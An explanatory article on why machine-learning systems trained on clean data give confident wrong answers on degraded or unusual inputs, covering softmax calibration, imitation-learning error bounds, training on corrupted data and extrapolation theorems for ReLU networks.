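# Why systems trained on clean data make confident errors on unusual and degraded inputs

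## What clean training, degraded input and confident error mean

Machine-learning systems learn mostly from good examples, such as sharp photographs with correct labels, edited prose and games between strong players. The inputs they receive in use are less tidy, and may include dark photographs, sentences full of typing errors or board positions unlike any in their training games. Systems often give wrong answers to such inputs, and sometimes the probability they assign to those answers hardly drops. A wrong answer with a high probability is called a confident error.

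In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network to classify handwritten digits, and it misread fewer than 2% of ordinary test digits. When they fed it random noise, it still assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it ranked most likely.

Much larger systems do something similar. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about an image without attaching one. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues measured confidence by counting replies without hedging, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel used a probability from the network's output. "Clean", "unusual" and "confident" each have several senses, and results that seem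 contradictory sometimes involve different ones.

### Senses of "clean"

Training data can be clean in three ways. They can be free of corruption, with nothing blurred, garbled or missing. They can be free of mistakes, with the right moves or labels recorded. They can also be selected for quality, which means a person or program threw out the worst examples. Common training sets meet these conditions in different combinations.

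Sharp photographs are free of corruption, though some of their labels may be wrong. Behaviour cloning trains a system to copy the actions recorded in expert demonstrations, such as those of a skilled driver. These demonstrations contain few mistakes but may well contain corruption, for example from rain on the driver's camera.

Web text is clean mainly in that filters have selected it. The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Its filters removed adult sites, pages that a classifier did not score as English, repetitive pages and near-duplicates. An older corpus, C4, also dropped every line without final punctuation, a rule that alone removes about 30% of the tokens. Some pipelines remove far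 more, and DCLM-Baseline, another filtered corpus, keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026).

Much of the text that filtering removes is text that a classifier did not score as English. When Mohri and colleagues applied only a language filter to a sample of Common Crawl, about 28% of the tokens remained. Quality filters are meant to remove junk. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) compares a better and a worse subset of FineWeb: the better subset has more coherent, article-style prose, and the worse has more templated listings, boilerplate and advertising fragments. None of these filters checks whether a sentence is true, and a page with a dozen misspellings can pass them all, so a language model trained on filtered text has still been trained on typos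 and falsehoods.

Researchers have not settled whether filtering helps. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a raw sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Once the models were large enough and trained for long enough, those trained on the raw sample did best. But the researchers scored the models on how well they predicted fairly well-formed text, which leaves open whether raw data also makes a model more reliable on garbled input.

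Self-play games, in which a program trains against copies of itself, fit the everyday meaning of "clean" worst of all. The data are free of corruption, since a board position in computer memory can't be blurry, but they are full of mistakes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a chess, shogi and Go program that starts from random play. Its games improve as it trains, and *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a queue in which better games replace earlier ones, so strong play has the most influence on the finished network.

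Wu (2019), who developed the open-source Go program KataGo, deliberately put some weak play back into its training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes giving 5% of training games a highly unusual opening and having the program try an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, occasionally one drawn uniformly at random. Wu wanted KataGo to cope with positions where both sides had played badly, which makes it more useful for analysing amateur games. Its training therefore included bad moves, so their absence cannot explain its failures. But those moves came from chance or from KataGo's own move probabilities, and they need not resemble the moves of an opponent with a plan.

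### What can be unusual about an input

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was rare or absent in training. A Go position that no strong player would reach is unusual but still legible, because every stone is visible and the rules determine who wins with best play. A degraded input has lost information or gained noise, as with blur, darkness or typing errors. An adversarial input is one that a person or a search procedure chose because the system fails on it. These categories overlap. For example, the attacks on Go programs described in a later section use positions that are both legible and adversarial.

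Results for degraded inputs do not necessarily apply to unusual but undamaged ones, or the reverse, partly because the right level of confidence differs. If blur has erased the difference between a 3 and an 8, the correct confidence is about 50%, and no network could do better. The strange Go position has a definite answer, so a program that gave 50% there would be missing something it could in principle work out. An experiment in which confidence falls under blur is therefore weak evidence about unusual inputs that don't look damaged.

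Average error on randomly corrupted inputs is a poor guide to worst-case error on adversarial ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built their test images from common corruptions and explicitly excluded worst-case changes. If a classifier fails on one in a million noisy copies of a photograph, a test on 10,000 random copies has roughly a 1% chance of finding any failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. One also cannot infer from a successful attack how often ordinary inputs cause the same error.

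### Where the confidence figure comes from

The last layer of an image classifier produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities that the softmax function computes from its raw scores, called logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 67%. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 87%, although the order of the classes hasn't changed. Hendrycks and Gimpel say that classifiers rarely spread probability evenly on unfamiliar inputs because softmax uses the fast-growing exponential function. A digit classifier also has no class for "not a digit", so it has to divide all the probability among the digits.

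Go and chess programs need a little more explanation. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two things: a policy, which is a probability for each move, and a value $v$, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Systems that split these jobs between two networks have a policy network and a value network. A tree search then uses both. It walks down the tree of possible continuations again and again, and in KataGo's version each step takes the move $m$ with the highest

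$$V(m) + k\,P(m)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(m)}$$

Here $V(m)$ is the average value found so far beyond move $m$, $P(m)$ is the policy's probability for that move, $N(m)$ counts earlier walks through it, $N$ is the total of these counts over all available moves, and $k$ is a constant. When a walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there. After a set number of visits, the program chooses its move according to how often the search went through each one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the policy controls the breadth of the tree and the value controls its depth. Search can therefore correct a misjudged position only by exploring beyond it, and a move with a tiny $P(m)$ gets few visits.

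In a game without draws, a value of 0.9 means a 95% chance of winning. In chess, a value of 0 could mean a certain draw or equal chances of winning and losing, so a value near 0 doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty. KataGo avoids some of this ambiguity by using a softmax over win, loss and no result. In both programs, the number predicts the outcome of games like those in training, between two copies of the same program. Even if the prediction is perfectly accurate for self-play, it can be wrong against a different kind of opponent.

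A language model applies a softmax over its whole vocabulary to get a probability for each possible next token. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each answer to measure internal confidence, and also prompted the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Token probability depends on wording as well as truth, because correct answers such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" split the probability between them. The stated number is generated text, and nothing in the mechanism ties it to the internal figure. Of the two models tested, Qwen2-VL-2B wrote numbers averaging 87 to 90 in every condition, and the other mostly wrote no number at all. These results show that the two measures can differ, but two small models and about 100 images per condition are too few to establish how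 much they differ in large models.

### Calibration and ranking

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its success rate: out of 100 answers at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. To measure the mismatch, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps by group size:

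$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives fifty answers at 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and fifty at 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 points.

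The ECE formula takes absolute values, so an ECE of 10 could come from either overconfidence or underconfidence. Here the model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 70%. More important for unusual inputs, ECE depends on the inputs used to measure it, so a model with a good score on sharp photographs may have a poor one on dark photographs. Guo and colleagues found overconfidence even on ordinary test images. They suggest that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its probabilities. The gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is therefore informative only when compared with the gap on familiar ones.

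A model's ability to rank its right answers above its wrong ones is separate from its calibration. The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Random ranking scores 50% and perfect ranking 100%. If a model gives 60 right answers at 99% confidence and 40 wrong ones at 85%, its ECE is very high, at 35 points, yet a cut-off at 90% separates right from wrong perfectly. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier is a milder real example. Its confidence averaged 86% on the digits it misread, but its AUROC was 97%.

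A model can also be well calibrated but unable to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. If it attaches 80% to every answer and is right 80% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On undamaged photographs of food, Ferdous found that stated and internal confidence looked equally well calibrated in Qwen2-VL-2B, but their AUROCs were 49% and 92% respectively. Both AUROCs depend on about one error, because the model got 99% of roughly 100 images right. The strongest motion-blur setting produced about seven errors, so its AUROCs of 57% and 96% are slightly more reliable.

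In practice, poor calibration is easier to deal with when confidence still tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Temperature scaling adjusts confidence by dividing all the logits by a single constant, chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. But it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if their confidence doesn't already differ.

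### Four explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for why confidence stays high when accuracy drops. These can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what happens as an input becomes less familiar.

According to the coverage view, these errors occur because the training data left out certain situations, so training never corrected the system's answers there. If so, errors should be concentrated where there are few training examples and become less common once training includes such inputs. It is less clear whether confidence should rise or fall on those inputs, since training never constrained it there.

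The extrapolation view attributes confident errors to the network's mathematics, which produces high confidence far from the training data, whatever those data were. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a version of this for a common family of networks. They showed that confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. This suggests that confidence should rise with distance from the training data. But pixel values have a fixed range, so a real image can't move arbitrarily far away, and the theorem does not directly apply to it.

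According to the representation view, a network turns an unfamiliar input into familiar internal features, and its later layers process those features as though the things they represent were present. A feature is a direction in latent space, the space of the network's internal activations, that corresponds to a recognisable property. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) report in *From Noise to Narrative* that more features become active as images and text lose their structure. If the representation view is right, confidence can stay level while the activations change considerably, and someone who inspects the activations should be able to predict errors that aren't apparent from the output.

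The incentive view is that training and testing reward an answer more than an admission of doubt. If so, as inputs get stranger, a model's internal probabilities should fall while its stated confidence and rate of answering stay high, and this gap should narrow when the scoring changes to reward declining to answer. This view fits language models better than it fits a digit classifier, which has no way to decline, so the classifier's 91% confidence on random noise probably needs one of the other explanations.

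## The view that training data left these situations out

Training changes a network's weights to lower its average error on the training examples. The coverage view starts from the fact that two networks with the same outputs on every training example have the same training error, even if their outputs differ on every other input. Training error therefore doesn't show which network is better on inputs unlike the examples, and the one that training happens to produce may do well or badly on them.

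Good examples widen the gap in the training data, because people and programs that are good at a task rarely get into trouble. Recordings of a skilled driver contain few moments with the car halfway off the road, and so few examples of how to get back. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a controller trained to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning program, which always jumped over obstacles from some way off. The controller sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it had nothing to copy, and it often stayed stuck. More recordings of the planner didn't help, because the planner never got stuck.

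### How one slip can lead to many

The problem is worst when a system's outputs affect its later inputs, as they do in driving, games and writing text one word at a time. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the performance gap between a behaviour-cloned system and the expert it imitates can then grow with the square of the length of the task.

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert reaches, the learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability $e_t$ at step $t$, and these probabilities average $e$ over the task, so they add up to $eT$. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same states as the expert would be, which means that the chance of a first mistake at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. After that mistake the learner may be in states that no demonstration covered.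 In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, $T-t+1$ steps in all, where the expert would have paid nothing. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

For an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected extra cost would be $eT$, or 0.1.

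The bound is somewhat loose in this example. If the error rate is 0.001 at every step and the first mistake is irreversible, the expected number of bad steps is about 4.9. That is still nearly fifty times the number expected if each mistake affected only one step. Only 9.5% of runs contain a mistake, but on average about half the steps in those runs are bad.

Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of $T$. In one of their examples, which they credit to Kääriäinen (2006), a system learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to work from its own previous prediction. With the same error rate and length, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes per sequence. Similarly, a language model learns from text that people wrote and then has to continue text that it wrote itself.

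Real tasks need not come close to the bound, which assumes that the learner cannot recover from a mistake. Many mistakes are harmless, and some lead back to familiar states. The derivation also doesn't involve confidence, so a learner that lost confidence after its first mistake would have the same bound as one that stayed certain, unless the unsure learner could stop or ask for help.

### Expert labels for the learner's own states

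If the trouble is that demonstrations don't cover the states a learner gets itself into, the obvious remedy is to collect examples there. Ross and colleagues proposed a way of doing so called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task. For each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken.
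3. A new learner trains on all the examples collected so far, old and new.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the learner that does best in validation is the final one.

In early rounds, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that the dataset doesn't fill with states that only a poorly trained learner would visit.

The guarantee for this approach uses a different bound. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $e$ in the states the learner reaches, and a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares a series of runs, starting with one in which the expert takes every step. In each later run, the learner takes one more step before the expert takes over, until the learner takes all $T$ steps. Each added step raises the cost by at most $u$ times the chance of a disagreement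 at that step, so the total extra cost is at most $ueT$. With $u = 1$ and the numbers used above, this bound is 0.1.

The improvement depends on $u$ being small, meaning that an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. An expert could recover after a car drifts out of its lane, but not after it goes over a cliff. When mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to $eT^2$.

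The two bounds also use different error rates. An error rate of 0.001 on the learner's own states is harder to achieve than the same rate on the expert's, since the learner's states may be more varied. DAgger's guarantee is useful only if some policy that the learner can represent does well on all the states collected over the rounds. DAgger also needs an expert to label those states, which takes a lot of work. For a language model, someone would have to write how a good writer would continue from each of the model's errors. Training on mistakes followed by corrections, which a later section covers, is a similar method that takes less work.

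DAgger worked well in the two game experiments. In the kart-racing experiment, a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space, and a simple linear controller learned to copy the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Extra laps by the human driver did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap (about 1,000 examples) per round, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In the Mario experiment, the controller learned to free itself from obstacles and covered an average of about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

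A third experiment, on handwriting, produced a much smaller gain. The program read each word letter by letter and used its guess for one letter as a clue to the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so mistakes had little chance to compound.

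The game results fit the coverage view closely. The type of controller stayed the same, and errors went away once the training data included the states in which they had occurred. The controllers were very simple by current standards, though, and a network that generalises better might need fewer examples of those states.

### When clean demonstrations are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth is less general than people had thought. They studied behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. Language models train on the same kind of loss.

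Their most favourable result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner could in principle represent the expert's rule exactly. If the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of possible rules and sees $n$ complete demonstrations, then, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\text{learner}) - J(\text{expert}) \;\lesssim\; T\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

This bound grows in proportion to $T$, as DAgger's does when mistakes are recoverable, but it requires no expert labels beyond the demonstrations. It is consistent with the $eT^2$ bound because the two start from different quantities. The $eT^2$ bound starts from the error rate at a single step, which need not fall as demonstrations get longer, because the steps within one demonstration depend on each other. The new proof limits how far the learner departs from the expert over a whole run. If the chance of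 any departure during a run is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, and the total cost of a run is at most $T$, then the extra cost is at most of order $T\log|\Pi|/n$.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After they adjusted for the larger total rewards in longer tasks, the gap between learner and expert did not widen with task length. Their simplified experiments on text generation mostly showed the same pattern, though the results were more mixed.

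More demonstrations help here, even though more laps did nothing for the kart. One likely reason for the difference is that a linear controller can't reproduce a person's steering exactly, so the kart experiment broke one of the assumptions. Human writing breaks another, because people don't always continue a sentence the same way. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when experts vary their actions. They also think that instability probably arises in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain it.

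Leaving situations out of the training data can be harmless if the system rarely encounters them. This can apply to a robot that starts each task in an ordinary state and goes wrong only through its own errors. But when someone gives a system a blurred photograph or steers a game into a strange position, the system is outside its training data from the start, even if it would rarely have got there by itself.

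### Training on text that contains errors

The most direct test of the coverage view is to put some errors into clean training data and see whether the system handles errors better later. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this with an artificial language. Its grammar starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces each symbol with two or three others, until only the digits 1, 2 and 3 are left. The resulting strings are a few hundred digits long. Whether a digit is allowed can depend on digits far back in the string, so a model can't rely on local patterns alone.

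Allen-Zhu and Li trained models about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (86 million parameters) on billions of digits of this language. To test them, they took the beginning of a correct string, gave each digit a 15% chance of being replaced at random, and had the model write the rest. A completion counted as right only if it fitted the original beginning, so the model had to work out what that was.

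| Errors in the training strings | Accuracy after a corrupted beginning |
|---|---|
| None | about 30% |
| Random changes to 15% of digits | about 79% |
| Random changes to 10% of the symbols one level above the digits | about 82% |
| Changes by a fixed rule to 5% of the symbols one level above the digits | about 60% |

It made little difference whether all the training strings contained errors or only a tenth of them. The third row matters most for the coverage view because its training errors put a well-formed group of digits in the wrong place, whereas the test errors changed single digits. Even a little training on one kind of error seems to have helped the models handle another kind. However, Allen-Zhu and Li ran each training setting only once, so small differences between the rows may be noise.

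The accuracies in the table are for text generated at a low temperature, which means dividing the logits by a constant below 1. This makes the most probable digit even more likely, while a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

At a temperature of 1, by contrast, the models trained on errors mostly continued correctly after a correct beginning but always made further mistakes after a corrupted one. When they wrote strings from scratch, the share with errors was close to the share in their training data. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "mode switch". The models had learned that errors occur together, because a training string with one error usually had several. More mistakes were therefore an accurate prediction of how a corrupted string would continue.

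The correct digit usually remained the most probable one even in the error-prone mode, so a low temperature restored the accuracy. Adding errors to the training data therefore gave the model the information it needed to repair a damaged beginning, but also taught it to imitate the damage. The settings at generation time determined whether the output showed repair or imitation.

### Training on wrong tokens in plain view

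Allen-Zhu and Li measured accuracy, not confidence. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing confidence. A diffusion language model fills in blanks anywhere in a text, many at a time, instead of writing from left to right. Standard training masks some tokens and scores the model's guesses for them. The visible tokens are all correct, and training ignores the model's outputs at those positions.

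Zhang and colleagues added a second training task, in which they replaced some visible tokens with wrong ones and scored the model on naming the right ones. Their main experiments were on computer code, but they also compared training with and without this task on Sudoku, using networks of about 37 million parameters and 36,000 puzzles. They took completed grids, replaced a tenth of the digits with wrong ones, and measured the probability that each network gave to the digit already in each cell. With standard training, this probability was on average about 8 times higher for correct digits than for wrong ones. With the added task, it was over 10,000 times higher, and still over 160 times higher when they corrupted 30% of the digits.

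This result does not clearly support the coverage view, because the two networks differed in more than what they had seen. Standard training gave no feedback on visible digits, right or wrong. The first network may therefore have failed because its training included no wrong digits, or because its outputs at those positions were never trained. Training a third network on inputs with wrong digits, but giving it no feedback on them, would help separate these explanations. The first network also gave wrong digits an eighth of the probability of correct ones, which would be unexpected under a strict form of the coverage view.

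Other results suggest that the choice of which positions to score matters in its own right. When Zhang and colleagues scored the correct visible tokens as well as the wrong ones in the experiments on code, the model became confident at more positions, and letting it revise its work several times no longer helped. The effect was modest and came from one training run for each version. They doubt that unfamiliarity alone explains why standard diffusion models miss errors, partly because of tests in which the wrong tokens came from a model's own five most likely guesses.

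The added task also helped LLaDA-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters. Before further training, when a short program contained one wrong token, the model gave that token the lowest confidence in the program 16.5% of the time. The figure was 15.2% after ordinary further training and 60.8% after training with visible wrong tokens.

Here "confidence" means the probability of the token already in the text, whereas elsewhere it usually means the probability of the model's best guess. At the corrupted positions, the retrained model gave the wrong token an average probability of 19%, but its best guess averaged 87%, so it had become confident that a different token belonged there. By the usual measure, the retrained model's confidence would have differed less between correct and corrupted positions than that of either version it was compared with. The experiment is good evidence that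 training can teach a model to spot errors, but it doesn't show much about whether a model becomes less certain when its input is strange.

The new skill also didn't carry over to the models' own incorrect programs, which none of them could repair. Those programs differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens, so repairing them was much harder than fixing one swapped token. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the models could tell that something was wrong.

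### The objection that web text is already messy

Large language models look like a counterexample to the coverage view. Even after filtering, their training data contains far more messy text than any person has read, yet typing errors still lower their accuracy, as a later section describes. If missing examples were the whole problem, this much exposure should have fixed it.

The mode switch suggests that training data can include degraded inputs without showing a good response to them. A web page with garbled sentences, for example, continues with whatever the same careless writer wrote next. DAgger's examples, by contrast, pair each bad state with an expert's action. Allen-Zhu and Li say that Llama and an older version of GPT-3 also tend to continue ungrammatical prompts with more mistakes at high temperatures, though they give no measurements.

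Defenders of the coverage view can also reply that messy writing and hard problems seldom appear together in training data. The web has plenty of misspelled restaurant reviews and plenty of carefully written algebra, but probably much less misspelled algebra with a correct solution. This is plausible, but almost any long input is a new combination of familiar parts, and models handle most new combinations well. If defenders can call any failed input a missing combination, no failure could count against their view.

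The view is more useful when someone specifies in advance which examples are missing, adds them and checks whether the errors go away, as in the kart and grammar experiments. KataGo is a harder case because it had serious blind spots even though its training included weak moves and strange openings. A defender can answer that KataGo played all those games against copies of itself, a narrow range of opponents that a later section discusses further.

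If clean data made models fragile, one would expect models trained on raw web text to cope better with bad input. Most of the filtering research covered here does not test this. Mohri and colleagues, for example, scored their models mainly by average loss on three collections of fairly clean text, so their results describe average performance on ordinary prose.

The advantage Mohri and colleagues found for raw data also depends on scale. It appeared after enough training in models with 330 million parameters or more, but a 15-million-parameter model trained on raw data showed no sign of catching up with those trained on the looser filters. The researchers estimate that, for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, using no filter might become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training.

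Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the training data: random strings of letters, and real web pages with the words in random order. Small models got worse. The 330-million-parameter model, however, eventually did better when trained on most of the mixtures with shuffled pages than when trained on the untouched data, perhaps because shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together. They describe large models as robust to junk, meaning that junk in the training data does little harm to performance on good text. This is separate from how a model handles junk in a question.

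The same caution applies to the other 2025 studies they cite. Saada and colleagues found that filtering with a quality classifier may raise benchmark scores without improving how well a model predicts high-quality text. Ru and colleagues mixed randomly generated integers into training and saw only a small drop in performance. Li and colleagues come closer to the coverage view. They argue that training on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which make toxic behaviour easier to remove later, but removing a behaviour is different from answering a damaged question correctly.

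A more direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on raw text and one on filtered text, and give both the same questions with and without typing errors. If the coverage view is right, the errors should reduce the raw-text model's accuracy less than the other model's. The difference might be small, because a tenth of the strings was enough in the grammar experiment, and filtered web text may already contain enough mess to produce most of the effect. Even with a clear result, missing examples can explain why a network gives unreliable answers to inputs it was never trained on, but not why it so often gives those answers a high probability instead of a middling one.

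## The view that network mathematics produces confidence far from the data

The network's arithmetic may be one source of the high probability. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an input leads to near-certainty, and the steps of their short proof matter for deciding which real inputs it covers.

### Why distance leads to certainty

A neural network repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a simple function to each number in the result. In many image classifiers this function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

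For any given input, some of the network's units have positive values and the rest are at zero. For all inputs that share the same pattern, ReLU multiplies each number by a fixed 1 or 0, so the whole network reduces to $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a constant matrix and $a$ is a constant vector. These inputs form a region with flat sides. The network has a finite number of units and therefore a finite number of regions, which makes it a piecewise affine function.

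Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $t$ moves it along a straight ray away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning it contains every point between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region can't return to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

In that last region, the gap between the scores of the leading class $k$ and another class $j$ is

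$$f_k(tx) - f_j(tx) = t\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $v_j$ are the rows of $V$ for the two classes. The first term grows in proportion to $t$ and the second stays fixed. Softmax confidence is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of $e^{-\text{gap}}$ over the other classes, so it approaches 100% as the gaps grow.

Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.2 times the input's distance from the origin. Confidence is then about 55% at distance 1, 88% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 50. Temperature scaling only makes confidence rise more slowly with distance. Dividing the scores by 10, for example, moves the 99.995% point from distance 50 to distance 500.

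The theorem has four conditions:

- The activation function must consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does, and the last layer must be linear. Convolutions, pooling and connections that skip layers are all allowed.
- No two classes may have identical rows in $V$, because the gap between them would then never grow. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.
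- The result holds for almost every direction. The exceptions are exact ties for the leading class, which take up no volume.
- The input must be free to grow without limit.

This behaviour comes from combining softmax with scores that keep growing, not from softmax alone. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each class score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal and softmax spreads the probability evenly.

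Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of colour photographs. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers cut those values back to the range, each classifier still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images. High confidence is therefore possible on valid images too, though these were odd ones. Multiplying by 8 and then cutting back sets nearly nine tenths of the colour values to their maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with dark specks.

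### How far real inputs lie from the data

If the brightest pixel in a photograph is at 80% of the maximum value, the photograph's pixel values can be multiplied by at most 1.25. In the two-class example, that would raise a confidence of 88% to about 92%.

Ordinary damage mostly doesn't move a photograph outwards. Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, so no value falls outside the picture's original range. Darkening multiplies the pixel values by a number below 1, which moves the photograph towards the origin if the network takes raw pixel values. Text can move even less, because a language model looks up a fixed vector for each token and a typing error only changes which vectors it looks up.

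Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) add in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that magnifying an input is a poor way to model unfamiliarity. A handwritten 7 with brighter ink is still a 7, and it isn't clear that a classifier should doubt it. Two-dimensional plots, where magnification is the obvious way to create an outlier, have shaped many people's intuitions about this subject.

The argument can also fail because of the network's design. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a vector of activations and divides the result by the vector's standard deviation. Two vectors that differ only in length therefore come out almost the same. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that the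 values in later layers, including the class scores, then stay within fixed limits. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, does not impose these limits. It rescales activations with averages collected during training, so very large inputs still produce very large activations.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence on squared error, a single layer normalisation anywhere keeps the expected output within a limit, however distant the input. Without one, some training sets produce arbitrarily large outputs. They also fitted small networks to a wave, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training points, the outputs of networks without normalisation continued in a straight line, while those of networks with it soon levelled off.

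Confidence can still be high when scores are limited. With two classes, a score gap that stops growing at 10 gives 99.995% confidence. Normalisation also doesn't set one limit for all networks, because Ziomek and colleagues show that different weights with the same, lowest possible training loss can produce arbitrarily large outputs. Their experiments didn't measure confidence, since the networks predicted quantities rather than classes.

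Other activation functions also remove the growth. Tanh and sigmoid, for example, are S-shaped functions that flatten out at both ends. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that the outputs of networks built with them approach a constant near the border of the training data, and that the constant depends heavily on those data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) limits its claim about runaway outputs to networks that predict unbounded quantities and have no normalisation. The ReLU theorem is correct, but it explains little about a network's confidence on a blurred photograph and does not apply to a standard transformer.

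### Reversion to the best constant guess

For inputs of ordinary size, however, confidence often falls with distance from the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared predictions with the "optimal constant solution", the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. Predictions tended to move closer to that constant as inputs became less like the training data.

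They tested this on eight datasets. A classifier trained on photographs of objects had to recognise sketches and artistic renderings of them, for example, and one trained on product photographs of furniture had to recognise clip art. Other tests used skin images from patients in different countries, blurred faces and product reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar the test inputs were, the researchers trained a small, separate classifier to tell them from the training inputs. The more easily it told them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

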